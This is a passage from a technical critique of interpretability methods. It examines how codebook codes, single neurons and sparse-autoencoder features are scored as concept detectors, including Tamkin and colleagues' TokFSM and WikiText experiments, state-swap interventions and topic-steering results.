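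Patterns that match too much distort the comparison in a different way. If a pattern for years also matches the number in "2500 metres", a code that fires only on years loses recall each time it correctly ignores such a number. A neuron that fires on any four-digit number starting with 2 gets full credit. The test then favours the neuron, even though the code is closer to the concept.

The choice of patterns can also favour one kind of unit. Tamkin and colleagues first collected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, then wrote expressions to fit them. They therefore tested whether any neuron matched a pattern that a code already appeared to match. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than the neurons'. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be biased toward codes, but point out that they searched the neurons exhaustively. That search helps, but it can't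 find neurons that specialize in patterns nobody wrote down. A fairer test would fix the list of concepts before looking at any units, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

A unit may also respond to a concept at a different token from the word that expresses it. In the children's-story model of Tamkin and colleagues, one code fires on mentions of fighting, but sometimes on "the" instead of "quarrel" next to it. Another, which they describe as a code for discovering or finding things, fires on "showed" in a sentence where Lily found a flower and showed it to her sister. They suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. With token-by-token labels, each such firing counts as a false positive and the word itself as a miss, so a code that always fired one token late would have zero precision and recall.

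One remedy is to accept a firing on the word or on any of the next three tokens. The window should extend forward because these models process text from left to right, so the activity at one token can reflect an expectation of a later word but not the word itself. A wider window also makes the test easier, because with four accepted positions for each occurrence, a detector that fires at random is right about four times as often. Any comparison of codes and neurons would have to use the same window for both and count recall by occurrences rather than by tokens.

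Concepts that cover several tokens need a similar decision. At the first word of "social security", the model cannot determine that "security" will follow. If the label marked both tokens, a detector that fired on every "security" in this phrase and nowhere else would have a recall of only 50%, so it makes more sense to label only the last token. Even a single word can span several tokens, because the tokenizer may keep "Harvard" whole after a space but split it into "Har" and "vard" elsewhere.

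For longer stretches of text, such as a comment in Python or a passage in French, Gurnee and colleagues suggest labelling the whole stretch and giving the classifier the neuron's average or maximum activation over it. This allows for neurons that fire at unpredictable points in the passage, but it loses some detail. A neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs can both look like detectors of French, because nearly every French passage has both nouns and verbs.

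### Which tokens should count as negatives?

Precision depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with the concept of being a politician. If the test contains only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron that fires on all political content can pass, because the politicians' names are the only political items. If the test instead contains politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron that fires on any person can pass, because few random tokens refer to people. To rule out both kinds of neuron, the negative examples have to include people who aren't politicians and political terms that aren't people, such as "The Democratic Party".

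The same researchers chose their negatives for compound words with this in mind. For "social security", the negatives were "social" followed by another word and "security" preceded by another word. A neuron that merely responds to "security" fails this test. For each of 21 compound words, they found many neurons that passed almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, these neurons also fired on a large variety of unrelated phrases, which the negatives had hardly sampled. A detector should be tested on both near misses and random text, since random text contains too few near misses to reveal a confusion between "social security" and "national security".

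Sampling causes another problem, even when the examples are well chosen. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted all its activations in the text, fewer than half were on paper titles. Most of the rest were on section titles, so the neuron apparently represents something closer to headings in general.

Both results can be true. For example, a text might contain 100 title tokens and a million others, and a neuron might fire on 95 of the title tokens and 120 of the others. Its precision is then 95/215, or 44%. If a test keeps all the title tokens but samples only 10,000 of the others, it will include about one false positive, which gives a precision of 99% and an F1 of about 0.97. Title tokens are about a hundred times more common in this sample than in the full text. Multiplying the sampled false positives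 by 100 would correct for this on average, but an estimate based on one or two tokens is very unreliable. When a text pattern supplies the labels, a program can check every token in ordinary text, so the test doesn't need to sample.

If the labels and negatives are sound, the errors can help show what a unit responds to. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit has a broader meaning than the label, or several unrelated ones, while high precision with low recall suggests a narrower meaning. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect passive verbs in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found one that fired on all of the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. No grammatical category that a linguist would think to label seems to match this neuron exactly.

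### Building the truth into the text

A researcher can generate text whose concepts are known from the start, instead of searching existing text for them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses generated sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The subject and object come from a list of 77 occupations, and the verb from a list of five. Each of the 159 concepts is a pair of a syntactic position and a word, such as subject-actor or verb-see. These labels distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", which a pattern that matches "actor" can't do.

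The labels also apply to whole sentences, so there is no need to guess where a unit will fire. Zhang and McCoy use the activation vector at the final full stop for three language models, and the sentence vector for three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They train sparse autoencoders on these vectors and measure, for each concept, how likely a feature is to be more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. They call this measure feature quality, and it is in effect an AUC. Ordinary autoencoders that keep their top *k* features scored between 72.5% and 97.9%, depending on the model. Supervised ones, whose training rewards features for matching the labelled concepts, scored between 97.3% and 99.99%.

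The supervised scores are close to what one would expect from a classifier trained on the answers. They show that the vectors contain the concepts, but not that a feature would come to match them without supervision. The ordinary autoencoders are a better test of that. The score is also an AUC, which is a poor measure of precision in ordinary text. Each occupation is the subject of about one sentence in 77. At that frequency, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 54%, compared with 0.09% for the concept that occurs once per 100,000 tokens.

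Zhang and McCoy chose these concepts to test a more specific idea about how sentences are represented. If $f_i$ is a vector for a word and $r_i$ is a vector for its position, the proposal is that the sentence's activation is approximately

$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{T}\Big) + b$$

Each product $f_i r_i^{T}$ is a table of numbers that binds a word to a position. "vec" flattens the sum of these tables into a single list, and $W$ and $b$ convert that list into the model's coordinates. The formula uses the same vector for "actor" whether the actor is seeing or being seen. Detectors calculated for every pair from a fitted version of this formula, without training an autoencoder, scored between 94.9% and 99.98%. Subject-actor may therefore be a combination of reusable parts rather than an indivisible concept, although fitting the formula also required the correct words and positions.

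### From a unit to its pattern

These tests all start with a concept and look for a unit that detects it. Often a researcher has a unit instead and wants to know what it means, so they look for a pattern that matches what it fires on. Researchers usually have a language model describe the unit in a sentence, but these descriptions can be long and vague. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace them with a small formal language modelled on regular expressions. They developed it by examining thousands of features from various models and adding a component whenever a recurring pattern needed one.

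| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" and other colours |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | a politician's title and surname |
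| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" or "a daisy" |

The first three are primitives, which specify a kind of text, and the others are modifiers, which restrict or combine them. Another modifier allows alternatives, so a pattern can accept either "and" or "or" between two colours. A codebook code that fires on months after a preposition might be written as `@{:context after a preposition:}([:field month:])`.

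In a semantic regex, only a symbol can be matched by comparing characters, as in an ordinary regular expression. A person or model has to decide whether "salmon" is a colour in a given sentence. Semantic regexes can therefore describe many more units than plain patterns can, but the ground-truth labels they provide depend on the judgement of whoever applies them.

Boggust and colleagues generate a description by showing GPT-4o-mini ten examples of text that strongly activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asking for a short explanation followed by a semantic regex. They then use GPT-4o-mini to test the description in several ways. In one test, it writes new examples from the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random text does. In others, it judges whether the description fits examples that activate the feature and random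 examples that don't. In the last test, the researchers strengthen or remove the feature while the model that contains it writes, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the description fits the text written with the feature strengthened.

Boggust and colleagues ran these tests on 100 sparse-autoencoder features per layer, from one autoencoder suite for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B. The semantic regexes performed about as well as the better of two methods that describe features in ordinary sentences, and beat the other on several measures. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the sentence methods. In one case, the sentence described a sequence "54" that indicated a year, a time or a numeric reference, while the semantic regex was `[:symbol 54:]`. Boggust and colleagues also report that the patterns helped people in a user study form accurate ideas of what features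 do, and they use the patterns' complexity to compare layers.

The tests miss different errors, so it is better to use more than one. A description that is too narrow can do well when the model writes examples from it, because all of them may activate the feature. A description that is too broad can do well when the alternatives are random text. For example, "a person" would distinguish a politician feature's examples from most random tokens, for the same reason that a person neuron could pass the politician test. The descriptions are also based only on the strongest activations, which can be misleading for graded features.

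Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, use a test that leaves less room for these errors. They treat each concept and each unit as a set of tokens, and arrange the sets in a lattice, which records which sets contain which others. Their units are sparse-autoencoder features, which they call neurons. They take 168,964 tokens from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of letters, apart from a possible leading space, and label each with its first letter. The labels are exact and cover every token, and a simple classifier can read them from the model's residual stream with 95.8% accuracy.

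For each of 36 autoencoders and 26 letters, Zhang and colleagues took the feature that fired on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the letter's tokens. In 5% of cases, at least 70% of the feature's firings were on that letter's tokens. Choosing the feature with the best F1 gave the same 5%. In the most common case, the feature caught nearly all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so about a third of its firings were correct. The extra tokens tended to have the letter in second position, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features represent something like "the letter near the start". Their examples for *b*, "getBean" and "listBox", suggest that the start of a word inside a longer token may also count.

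A feature can also have low recall because the autoencoder sometimes uses another feature in its place. In one autoencoder, the feature for *s* missed 682 test tokens that begin with *s*. On 306 of these, the autoencoder instead used a feature for the letter sequence "st", which also fires on tokens such as "isStatic". This autoencoder allows only 40 features to be active at once, so they compete for selection as codes do, and codes may miss occurrences for the same reason.

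Zhang and colleagues worked in the other direction, asking a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to describe 150 randomly chosen features. For each feature, they gave it 30 tokens on which the feature fired and 30 on which it did not, matched for length, frequency and whether they were English words. The model had to write a rule of at most 20 words or report that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, they gave it only the rule and a fresh set of tokens, and it picked out the tokens that satisfied the rule. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of the feature's tokens it accepted and the share of other tokens it rejected, was at least 0.75. The model wrote a rule for 79% of the features, but only 26% passed.

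Even a rule that passes can be a poor description. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, and a rule accepts 80% of those and 10% of the rest, its balanced accuracy is 0.85, but only 7.5% of the tokens that satisfy the rule activate the feature. In the study, the rule for the *b* feature scored 0.93 on the fresh sample, which contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring descriptions on the whole vocabulary. Their data are isolated tokens, which are unlikely to reveal a clear pattern in features that depend on context, so the 26% may be too low for features in general.

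They also checked whether a language model can recognize good descriptions just by reading them. For 120 pairs of features that often fire together, the model described the tokens on which both fire, and then judged whether this overlap captured what the two features have in common. Its answer was yes for 38% of the overlaps whose descriptions later did well on fresh tokens, and for 37% of the others.

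## Do discrete codes detect concepts better than single neurons?

Codes were more precise than single neurons in both comparisons that Tamkin and colleagues ran. In a small model trained on sequences of numbers, codes for hidden states averaged 97.1% precision, while the best single neurons averaged 70.5% at the same recall. In a 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, codes for concepts such as years had an average precision over 30% higher than that of the best neurons. These figures come from the October 2023 preprint, and Tamkin and colleagues repeat the general claims without precision figures in the abstract of the 2024 conference version. The gaps are large, but the "neurons" in the search were coordinates of block outputs rather than neurons in the strict sense, and the search put them at a disadvantage in other ways too.

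### A machine with a hundred states

Tamkin and colleagues used their synthetic dataset, TokFSM, to score detectors against a known truth. The data comes from a finite state machine, an abstract device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves from one to another. Each of its 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, has ten randomly chosen, equally likely successors. The model receives the states one digit at a time, so 18-00-39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. A full sequence has 128 digits.

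To predict the next digit well, the model has to combine two digits into a state, work out which states can follow, and turn one of those back into digits. The machine picks each next state at random from ten equally likely successors. That choice has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.30, spread over two digits, so even an ideal model has a loss of about 1.15 per digit. A four-layer transformer with token vectors of 128 numbers and no codebooks reached a loss of 1.179.

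No single token identifies the state. The second digit of state 40 is 0, which is also the second digit of nine other states. A unit that responded to every 0 in that place would detect state 40 with a precision of about 10%. A precise detector also needs information about the preceding 4, which only attention can bring to the position of the 0. In this architecture, each layer's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the first MLP block cannot use the first attention block's output. This explains why the first MLP codebook uses only 11 codes, presumably one for each digit and one for a start-of-text marker. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for whole states in the other three MLP layers, including code 2543 in the third layer, which fires on the 0 of state 40.

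The labels are exact, unlike most labels for ordinary text. False matches can occur when the digits 4 and 0 fall on either side of a boundary, as in 54-05. The code for the comparison has an option that avoids this by counting only matches at every other position. It is public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software.

For each state code, the researchers searched for the neuron with the highest precision at that code's recall. Precision averaged 97.1% for the codes and 70.5% for these neurons. About one token in 200 is the second digit of a given state, so a detector that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.5%. The best neurons were far better than chance, and a neuron at 70% must respond to something close to the combination of both digits. But about 30% of their firings were wrong, compared with about 3% for the codes.

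Tamkin and colleagues plot the precision of each code against that of its best neuron without showing the recall at which they compared them. This makes both averages harder to interpret. A neuron with 70% precision is a good detector if it catches nearly every occurrence of a state, but a poor one if it catches only a fifth of them. Similarly, a code could reach 97% precision because it covers only some of the contexts in which a state occurs, while other codes cover the rest.

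Tamkin and colleagues also take the result as evidence that codebooks can minimize superposition in this setting, and their 2024 abstract describes the dataset as having "far more hidden states than neurons". Whether it does depends on what we count. Besides the 100 states, we could count combinations of a state and the digit that follows it, since some codes fire on these. The machine allows 686 such combinations, because the ten successors of a state begin with about seven different digits on average. That makes 786 features, compared with 128 neurons in an MLP layer. But the precision comparison covers only the 100 states, and 128 neurons are enough to give each state its own. The 128 are also probably output coordinates. If the blocks have the usual four hidden units per output coordinate, each has 512 neurons in the strict sense and the four layers have 2,048. The network may therefore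 have had room to give every state a clean coordinate of its own, though it evidently did not.

### The network with one code at a time

The tested network was the most constrained of those with codebooks on both attention heads and MLP blocks, as the results of Tamkin and colleagues show:

| Codes selected at each place | Codebook size | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no codebooks | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
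| 1 (tested for detection) | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.32% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

The loss rises from 1.179 to 1.269. Since 1.15 of that loss is unavoidable, the avoidable part grows about fourfold, which is more consistent with the large fall in valid transitions than the small rise in total loss is.

Using only one code at each place also makes high precision more likely. The selected code is then everything an MLP block adds to the residual stream at that position. After the second digit of a state, the most useful information to add is probably which state it is, so training pushes the network toward state-specific codes, which the test is designed to find. With 16 codes at each place, a combination of codes could identify the state even if no single code were specific to it. Tamkin and colleagues report precision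 only for the network with one code, so we don't know whether single codes would still beat neurons by this much in a network that had learned the machine well.

The 97.1% average also covers only state codes, which the researchers had already identified as firing reliably on one state. Other codes fire on several states, and some have no pattern that the researchers could recognize. One code fires on the 9 in "489", whether the digits belong to 04-89 or to 48-90, so it doesn't correspond to a single state. In their Stanford AI Lab post, Tamkin and colleagues say that almost every state got its own code in the MLP codebook, which suggests that state codes cover most of the machine. But the public source code for the comparison includes a function that finds codes for a given pattern and, by default, returns only those with a precision above 50%. If the researchers assembled the state codes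 this way, no code in the average could score below 50%, while a neuron could.

### Years, months and names in Wikipedia articles

Natural text has no list of hidden states, so the researchers started from codes that seemed to have a simple meaning and wrote a regular expression for each. They then compared codes and neurons at matched recall, as in TokFSM. Their software, also on Hugging Face, can record each code's description, regular expression, precision, recall, and the number of times it fired.

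Tamkin and colleagues give five examples of codes from the WikiText model:

| Layer and head | Apparent meaning | Passages where the code fires |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 12 | months after a preposition | "in August", "on 7 December" |
| 4, 15 | evaluative words | "progressed well", "successfully teleported" |
| 1, 9 | names starting with B | "Bahamas", "Boulting", "Bockscar" |
| 4, 14 | years in the 2000s | "2011", "2014", "2010" |
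| 9, 3 | square units | "square miles", "square metres" |

A short pattern can capture some of these meanings much better than others. Years are easy to match, but a pattern for names starting with B has to exclude "But" at the start of a sentence, and no short pattern covers evaluative words. The comparison is therefore limited to concepts with a recognizable spelling.

A pattern can also be broader than the code it was written for. If the pattern for the August and December code listed all twelve months, every month without a preposition would count as a miss. The code's precision would not change, but its recall would fall. The neuron would then only have to match that lower recall, where neurons are usually more precise.

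The results also depend on which token is labeled. For each match, the comparison software labels only the token containing the first character of the match, or of a part that the researcher marks with parentheses. A tokenizer may split a name such as "Bockscar" into several tokens. If the researcher marks the token on which the code fires, a neuron that fires on the same name one token later is not counted as detecting it. Someone who writes a pattern to fit a code can therefore fit both what the code detects and the token on which it fires, although another neuron in the search may happen to fire on that token too.

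The codes' advantage of over 30% in average precision could mean more than 30 percentage points or more than 30% of the neurons' score. If the codes averaged 90%, the neurons would average below 60% in the first case and below about 69% in the second. The TokFSM gap is 26.6 points, or 38% of the neurons' score. Tamkin and colleagues don't report the two averages or the number of patterns in the paper, but they say the complete list of patterns is in their public code. Their online demo doesn't help to check individual results, because all the models stored for it were trained on children's stories.

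### How much could selection explain?

The patterns were fitted to codes that already looked good, so codes were guaranteed some advantage. Tamkin and colleagues say the exhaustive neuron search mitigates this bias, but the search doesn't affect which patterns are on the list, and that can matter a lot.

Suppose simple patterns could capture 1,000 concepts in a text. Codes detect 100 of them well and neurons also detect 100 well, with ten concepts in both groups, about as many as expected by chance. Codes and neurons are then equally good overall. But a researcher who starts from the 100 concepts that codes detect well will find a good neuron for only ten of them, however thorough the search. Starting from the 100 concepts that neurons detect well would show an equally large advantage for neurons.

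One could check this by running the test in reverse: collect neurons that seem to have simple meanings, write patterns for them, and search all the codes for ones that detect the same patterns. Each code has only one recall, so the neuron's threshold would have to be adjusted to match each candidate code. If codes still did better on patterns written for neurons, that would be strong evidence that codes are the better detectors.

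Selection is less of a problem in TokFSM, because the 100 states existed before anyone looked at a code. Codes outperformed single neurons there by a wide margin, so selection seems unlikely to explain their whole advantage in general. It could still explain much of the gap on Wikipedia text. The two models differ too much in size, data and number of active codes to estimate one's result from the other's.

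The selected codes are also weak evidence about typical codes. Tamkin and colleagues report that most codes in their one-layer models had a comprehensible meaning, but that many in the larger models did not. The larger model could have a few hundred excellent detectors among millions of codes that nobody can interpret and still produce the same average.

### Which neurons did the search cover?

Tamkin and colleagues say that they searched "all 410 million neurons" in the network. This is almost certainly a slip, because 410 million is the number of parameters. A parameter is a weight that stays the same for every text, while a neuron is a value that the network computes afresh at each token. The other relevant quantities are much smaller:

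| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in the WikiText model | 24 layers × 16 heads × 10,000 | 3,840,000 |
| MLP neurons in the strict sense, at the usual width | 24 layers × 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Coordinates in the public search code | 24 layers × 2 blocks × 1,024 | 49,152 |

The comparison code on Hugging Face treats the output coordinates of attention and MLP blocks as neurons. Its comments refer to "attention and mlp output neurons", and it keeps the values for both kinds of block in a single array, with the same number of coordinates for each. The hidden layer of an MLP block would normally be four times too wide for this array. Counting neurons this way gives 49,152 candidates for the WikiText model, less than 1/8,000 of the number of parameters, and 1,024 for TokFSM.

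These coordinates have no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect a concept such as "year" to line up with one of them. A concept is more likely to line up with a neuron in the strict sense, taken just after the nonlinearity. Arora and his co-authors needed much smaller sets of neurons for subject-verb agreement, which gives some reason to think that the 98,304 neurons in the strict sense would do better than the 49,152 coordinates did.

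The search also counts a neuron as firing only when its value is at or above a threshold. This suits neurons in the strict sense, whose values rarely fall much below zero, but an output coordinate can be strongly negative. For example, a coordinate that is close to −4 on years and close to 0 on everything else would be an excellent detector of years if its sign were reversed. In the search, however, any threshold low enough to include the years also includes nearly every other token. Searching both ends of each coordinate's range would fix this and at most double the number of candidates.

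Neurons in attention outputs have another disadvantage. Each codebook in the WikiText model works on the output of one attention head, which is a vector of 64 numbers. The neurons used for comparison are probably coordinates of the whole attention block's output, which combines all 16 heads. If one head detects months, its codebook receives that head's signal alone, while each coordinate of the block's output mixes it with the outputs of the other 15 heads. Part of the codes' advantage may therefore come from reading a single head rather than from being discrete. Searching for the best neuron among the same head's 64 coordinates would separate the two effects.

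It is also unclear which network the neurons came from. Tamkin and colleagues describe the script that prepares the activations as taking both the original model and the codebook model as input, and the comparison functions would accept activations from either. If the neurons came from the original model, the test compares units in two different networks, and retraining may have made concepts easier to detect in the codebook model. If they came from the codebook model, retraining may have made the neurons worse detectors, since the network no longer depended on single neurons to carry specific information.

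In the TokFSM network, the second possibility would make the outcome nearly certain in advance for MLP coordinates read after the codebook. The block's output there is always one of the code vectors, so a coordinate can take only as many values as there are codes in use. A threshold on the coordinate selects every code whose value is high enough, so the coordinate can match a single code exactly only if that code has the highest value. With 128 coordinates, this can be true of at most 128 codes, barring ties, while the second MLP layer had 1,027 active codes.

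The search favours neurons because it chooses the best one and measures its precision on the same text, so some of the chosen neurons will have scored well by chance. This should hardly matter in TokFSM, where every state occurs many times, but it matters more for a rare pattern in Wikipedia text.

### Other detectors that could explain the gap

The tests support the claim that some codes detect some concepts more precisely than any single coordinate of a block's output, at least when only high values count as detections. We can't tell from them which property of codes is responsible, because Tamkin and colleagues compared codes only with single neurons, and the two differ in several ways. Codes point in directions that don't line up with single coordinates, there are more of them, they are either on or off, and they belong to a retrained network.

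Testing combinations of neurons would show whether the oblique direction is enough to match a code. In the network that marked eight months with three neurons, a code for August would look four times as good as any single neuron, although the sum of the three neurons detects August as well as the code does. A k-sparse probe, a linear classifier trained on at most *k* neurons, could show whether two or three neurons together match a code.

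A linear probe on the whole activation vector would go further and estimate how well the best single direction can detect a concept. The original TokFSM network must represent the current state somewhere, since 96.77% of its transitions are valid. If a probe could read the state from that network with nearly perfect precision, the codes would have made existing information easier to find without a classifier. If the probe did much worse than the codes, retraining would have produced a cleaner representation than the original network's. The comparison would slightly favor the probe, because only the probe learns from labels. Tamkin and colleagues say that collecting labelled data and training a classifier may often be more effective for detecting a particular feature. They see codes as useful because they are available ready-made.

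A test with codes made of random vectors would show how much depends on learning. If the activations for each state form a tight cluster, almost any fine division of the space will put most clusters in regions of their own, even if it just assigns each activation to the nearest of 10,000 random codes. Such codes could therefore be precise without being trained on the network. Some would split a state between them and so have low recall, which the matched threshold would take into account. The test would take little compute, because the random codes would only label the original network's activations, without replacing them.

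Testing random directions would also show how much codes benefit from having more candidates to choose from. The WikiText model has 78 codes for every coordinate in the search. As a crude model, suppose that each unit's quality as a detector of years is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, whether the unit is a code or a coordinate. The best of 49,152 coordinates would then be about 4.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 3.84 million codes about 5.1. The best code would therefore beat the best coordinate by nearly one standard deviation, even though codes are no better on average. The real advantage of having more candidates is probably smaller, since many codes may never fire and the researchers found theirs by reading examples rather than by ranking all of them.

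Features from sparse autoencoders would be the codes' closest competitors, because there are many of them, their directions need not align with single neurons, their strengths are graded, and they leave the model unchanged. Tamkin and colleagues compare the two approaches at length but do not test them against each other experimentally. They describe the 2023 studies that applied sparse autoencoders to language models as concurrent work, so ready-made features were hardly available at the time. A fair test would score such features on patterns chosen in advance, with thresholds set so that their recall matches that of the codes.

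## Does the model use its codes?

A code can fire on every year in a text and still make no difference to what the model predicts. Suppose the code's vector is (1, 1), and every later layer depends only on the difference between those two coordinates. Adding this vector leaves the difference unchanged, so the later layers compute the same thing whether or not the code is selected. Precision and recall can't reveal this because they measure only how well the code's firings match the text.

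Training makes useless codes less likely, since the network has to predict the next token through its codebooks. But the reconstruction loss also rewards copying parts of the activation that later layers ignore. Tamkin and colleagues found a possible case in TokFSM, their sequences of two-digit states. Codes in several attention heads fire on all states that begin with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have unrelated successors. Such a code may help a later layer identify the full state, or it may have no function, and the tokens on which it fires aren't enough to determine which.

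An intervention can show whether the model uses a code, because it changes the code while leaving the text alone. If the prediction then changes as the code's supposed meaning implies, the later computation depends on the code. Tamkin and colleagues give this reason for going beyond the precision test in their Stanford AI Lab post.

### Swapping one state for another

Suppose the TokFSM network has just processed state 40. At the final digit, 0, an MLP codebook selects its code for that state. The researchers replace this code with one that fires on state 59 and recompute everything that follows. The input is still 40, but a network that relies on the code should now predict the first digit of a successor of 59. Because the codebook selects only one code at each position, the swap replaces the MLP block's whole output there.

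To measure success, Tamkin and colleagues compare the network's next-token distribution, $P$, with the distribution for the target state, $Q$. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Comparing each distribution with their average keeps the result finite even when a digit has zero probability in only one of them. The researchers averaged the divergence over 500 random state transitions and rescaled it so that the value without a swap is 1.

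In a simplified example, only three digits are possible, and the successors of the target state begin with 5 or 9 equally often:

| Network's prediction | Digit 1 | Digit 5 | Digit 9 | JSD from target | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| After a successful swap | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| After losing track of the state | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

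The last row shows that a swap can lower the divergence just by confusing the network, and the same is true in TokFSM. A typical state there has ten successors that begin with seven different digits, for example with three digits used twice and four used once. Two random states of this kind differ by about 0.33 bits on average. A completely confused network, which gives all ten digits equal probability, would differ from the target by only 0.19 bits and so would score about 0.57.

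The actual effect was much stronger than that. Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction almost entirely to the target state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes, which fire on a digit that follows a particular state, made the prediction almost identical to the target's. Merely confusing the network couldn't produce such a close match, so this is good evidence that the network uses these codes.

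### Where the state is stored

Swapping the codes in one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the network stores the state mainly across several MLP layers.

This makes two simpler arrangements unlikely. If one early MLP layer identified the state and later layers relied only on its code, swapping that code should change the later codes too, because the network recomputes them after the swap. If only the last layer's code mattered, swapping it should be enough. More probably, several layers identify the state from the same two digits, and each helps predict that state's successors. After a swap in one layer, the others still favour the successors of the old state.

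The small effect of swapping the attention codes is harder to interpret. Attention must carry part of the state, since only attention can bring the 4 of state 40 to the position of the 0. But the swap does not change the current digit. If the target is state 59, the new codes may indicate a first digit of 5 while the token's own vector still indicates a 0, which together suggest state 50. The small effect therefore shows that attention codes do not determine the prediction by themselves, though they may still carry information that the MLP blocks need.

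Where the model holds information also depends on the position in the text. Tamkin and colleagues note that the same MLP layer can hold one kind of information at a state's first digit and another at its second, so they advise caution about saying without qualification that a layer stores a concept.

A successful swap also leaves some doubt about what a code means. The code for 40 could mean "the current state is 40" or "the next digit is probably a 0, 4 or 5", and the swap would produce the same result either way. The codes that fire for several states with similar successors seem closer to the second meaning. The reported measure covers only the next token, and measuring the effect on the token after that could help distinguish the two meanings. Predicting the second digit of the next state also requires the current state's identity, so a code that carries this identity should affect that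 prediction too.

### Making a model write about football

For ordinary text, the researchers tested whether codes could change the topic a language model writes about. To find topic codes, they kept only codes that fired on more than half the tokens of at least one sequence. They then read the tokens these codes fired on and selected by hand the codes that often fired on other text about the same topic.

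They forced the chosen codes on at every token of a prompt and at every token the model generated. The WikiText model selects eight codes per attention head, which leaves two ways to do this. In the "one code" condition, each topic code replaced the selected code that fitted the activation least well. In the "all codes" condition, eight copies of one topic code replaced all eight. Tamkin and colleagues report how often the resulting texts mentioned the topic:

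| Topic | No steering | One code | All codes | Topic codes | Heads containing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55% | 75% | 18 | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 18 | 8 |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% | 12 | 5 |
| Song | 20% | 32.5% | 85% | 17 | 11 |

The children's-story model was tested only in the first condition, where mentions of dragons rose from 2.5% to 65% and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The topic often appeared many words after the prompt, where it suited the context. For instance, with song codes on, a text that began "The team won" continued with a Grammy award instead of a Grand Prix.

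The "one code" condition is a stronger intervention than its name suggests, because when several topic codes belonged to the same head, the researchers activated all of them. For video games, they activated 18 codes across four heads, replacing an average of 4.5 of the eight codes in each. The effect is still striking, since those four heads are about 1% of the model's 384 heads.

The "all codes" condition creates a state that the model can't reach by itself, because a codebook never selects the same code twice. Eight copies of one code also add up to a vector eight times as long as that code, whereas eight different codes of equal length at right angles to one another would add up to a vector only about 2.8 times as long as one code. The number of copies acts as a steering strength, and the results depend on it a good deal. Yet Tamkin and colleagues say that codes have an advantage over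 other steering vectors because users don't need to try many strengths.

### How much the counts can support

The researchers do not state how many texts they generated per condition, but it was almost certainly 40. All 26 rates for the two models are multiples of 2.5%, or one in 40. With 80 texts per condition, about half the rates would probably have fallen between these multiples.

Forty texts are enough to show the larger effects. The number of texts about football rose from 3 to 19 with one code replaced, and to 38 with all codes replaced. The smaller effects are less certain. With one code replaced, texts about movies rose from 11 to 17 and texts about songs from 8 to 13. Both differences are less than one and a half times their standard error, so chance could easily explain them. With all codes replaced, the increases are far too large to be explained by chance.

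A text counted as mentioning a topic if it contained a word from a short list. For video games, the only word was "game", which also occurs in reports of football matches. The football list included "goal", "player" and "league", which suit hockey equally well, and the movie list included "television" and "media". The princess list contained "king". If the program matched those letters inside longer words, it would also have counted "looking" and "taking", which might help explain why 40% of unsteered stories passed. These errors affect texts with and without steering, so they can't easily account for a rise from 7.5% to 95%, but they make it less clear what the rise measures. A single passing mention also counts as much as a whole article on the subject.

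It would also help to know whether each set of codes is specific to its topic. The paper reports word counts only for each topic under its own codes. Counting every topic's words under every set of codes would show whether, for example, the football codes also produce words about video games.

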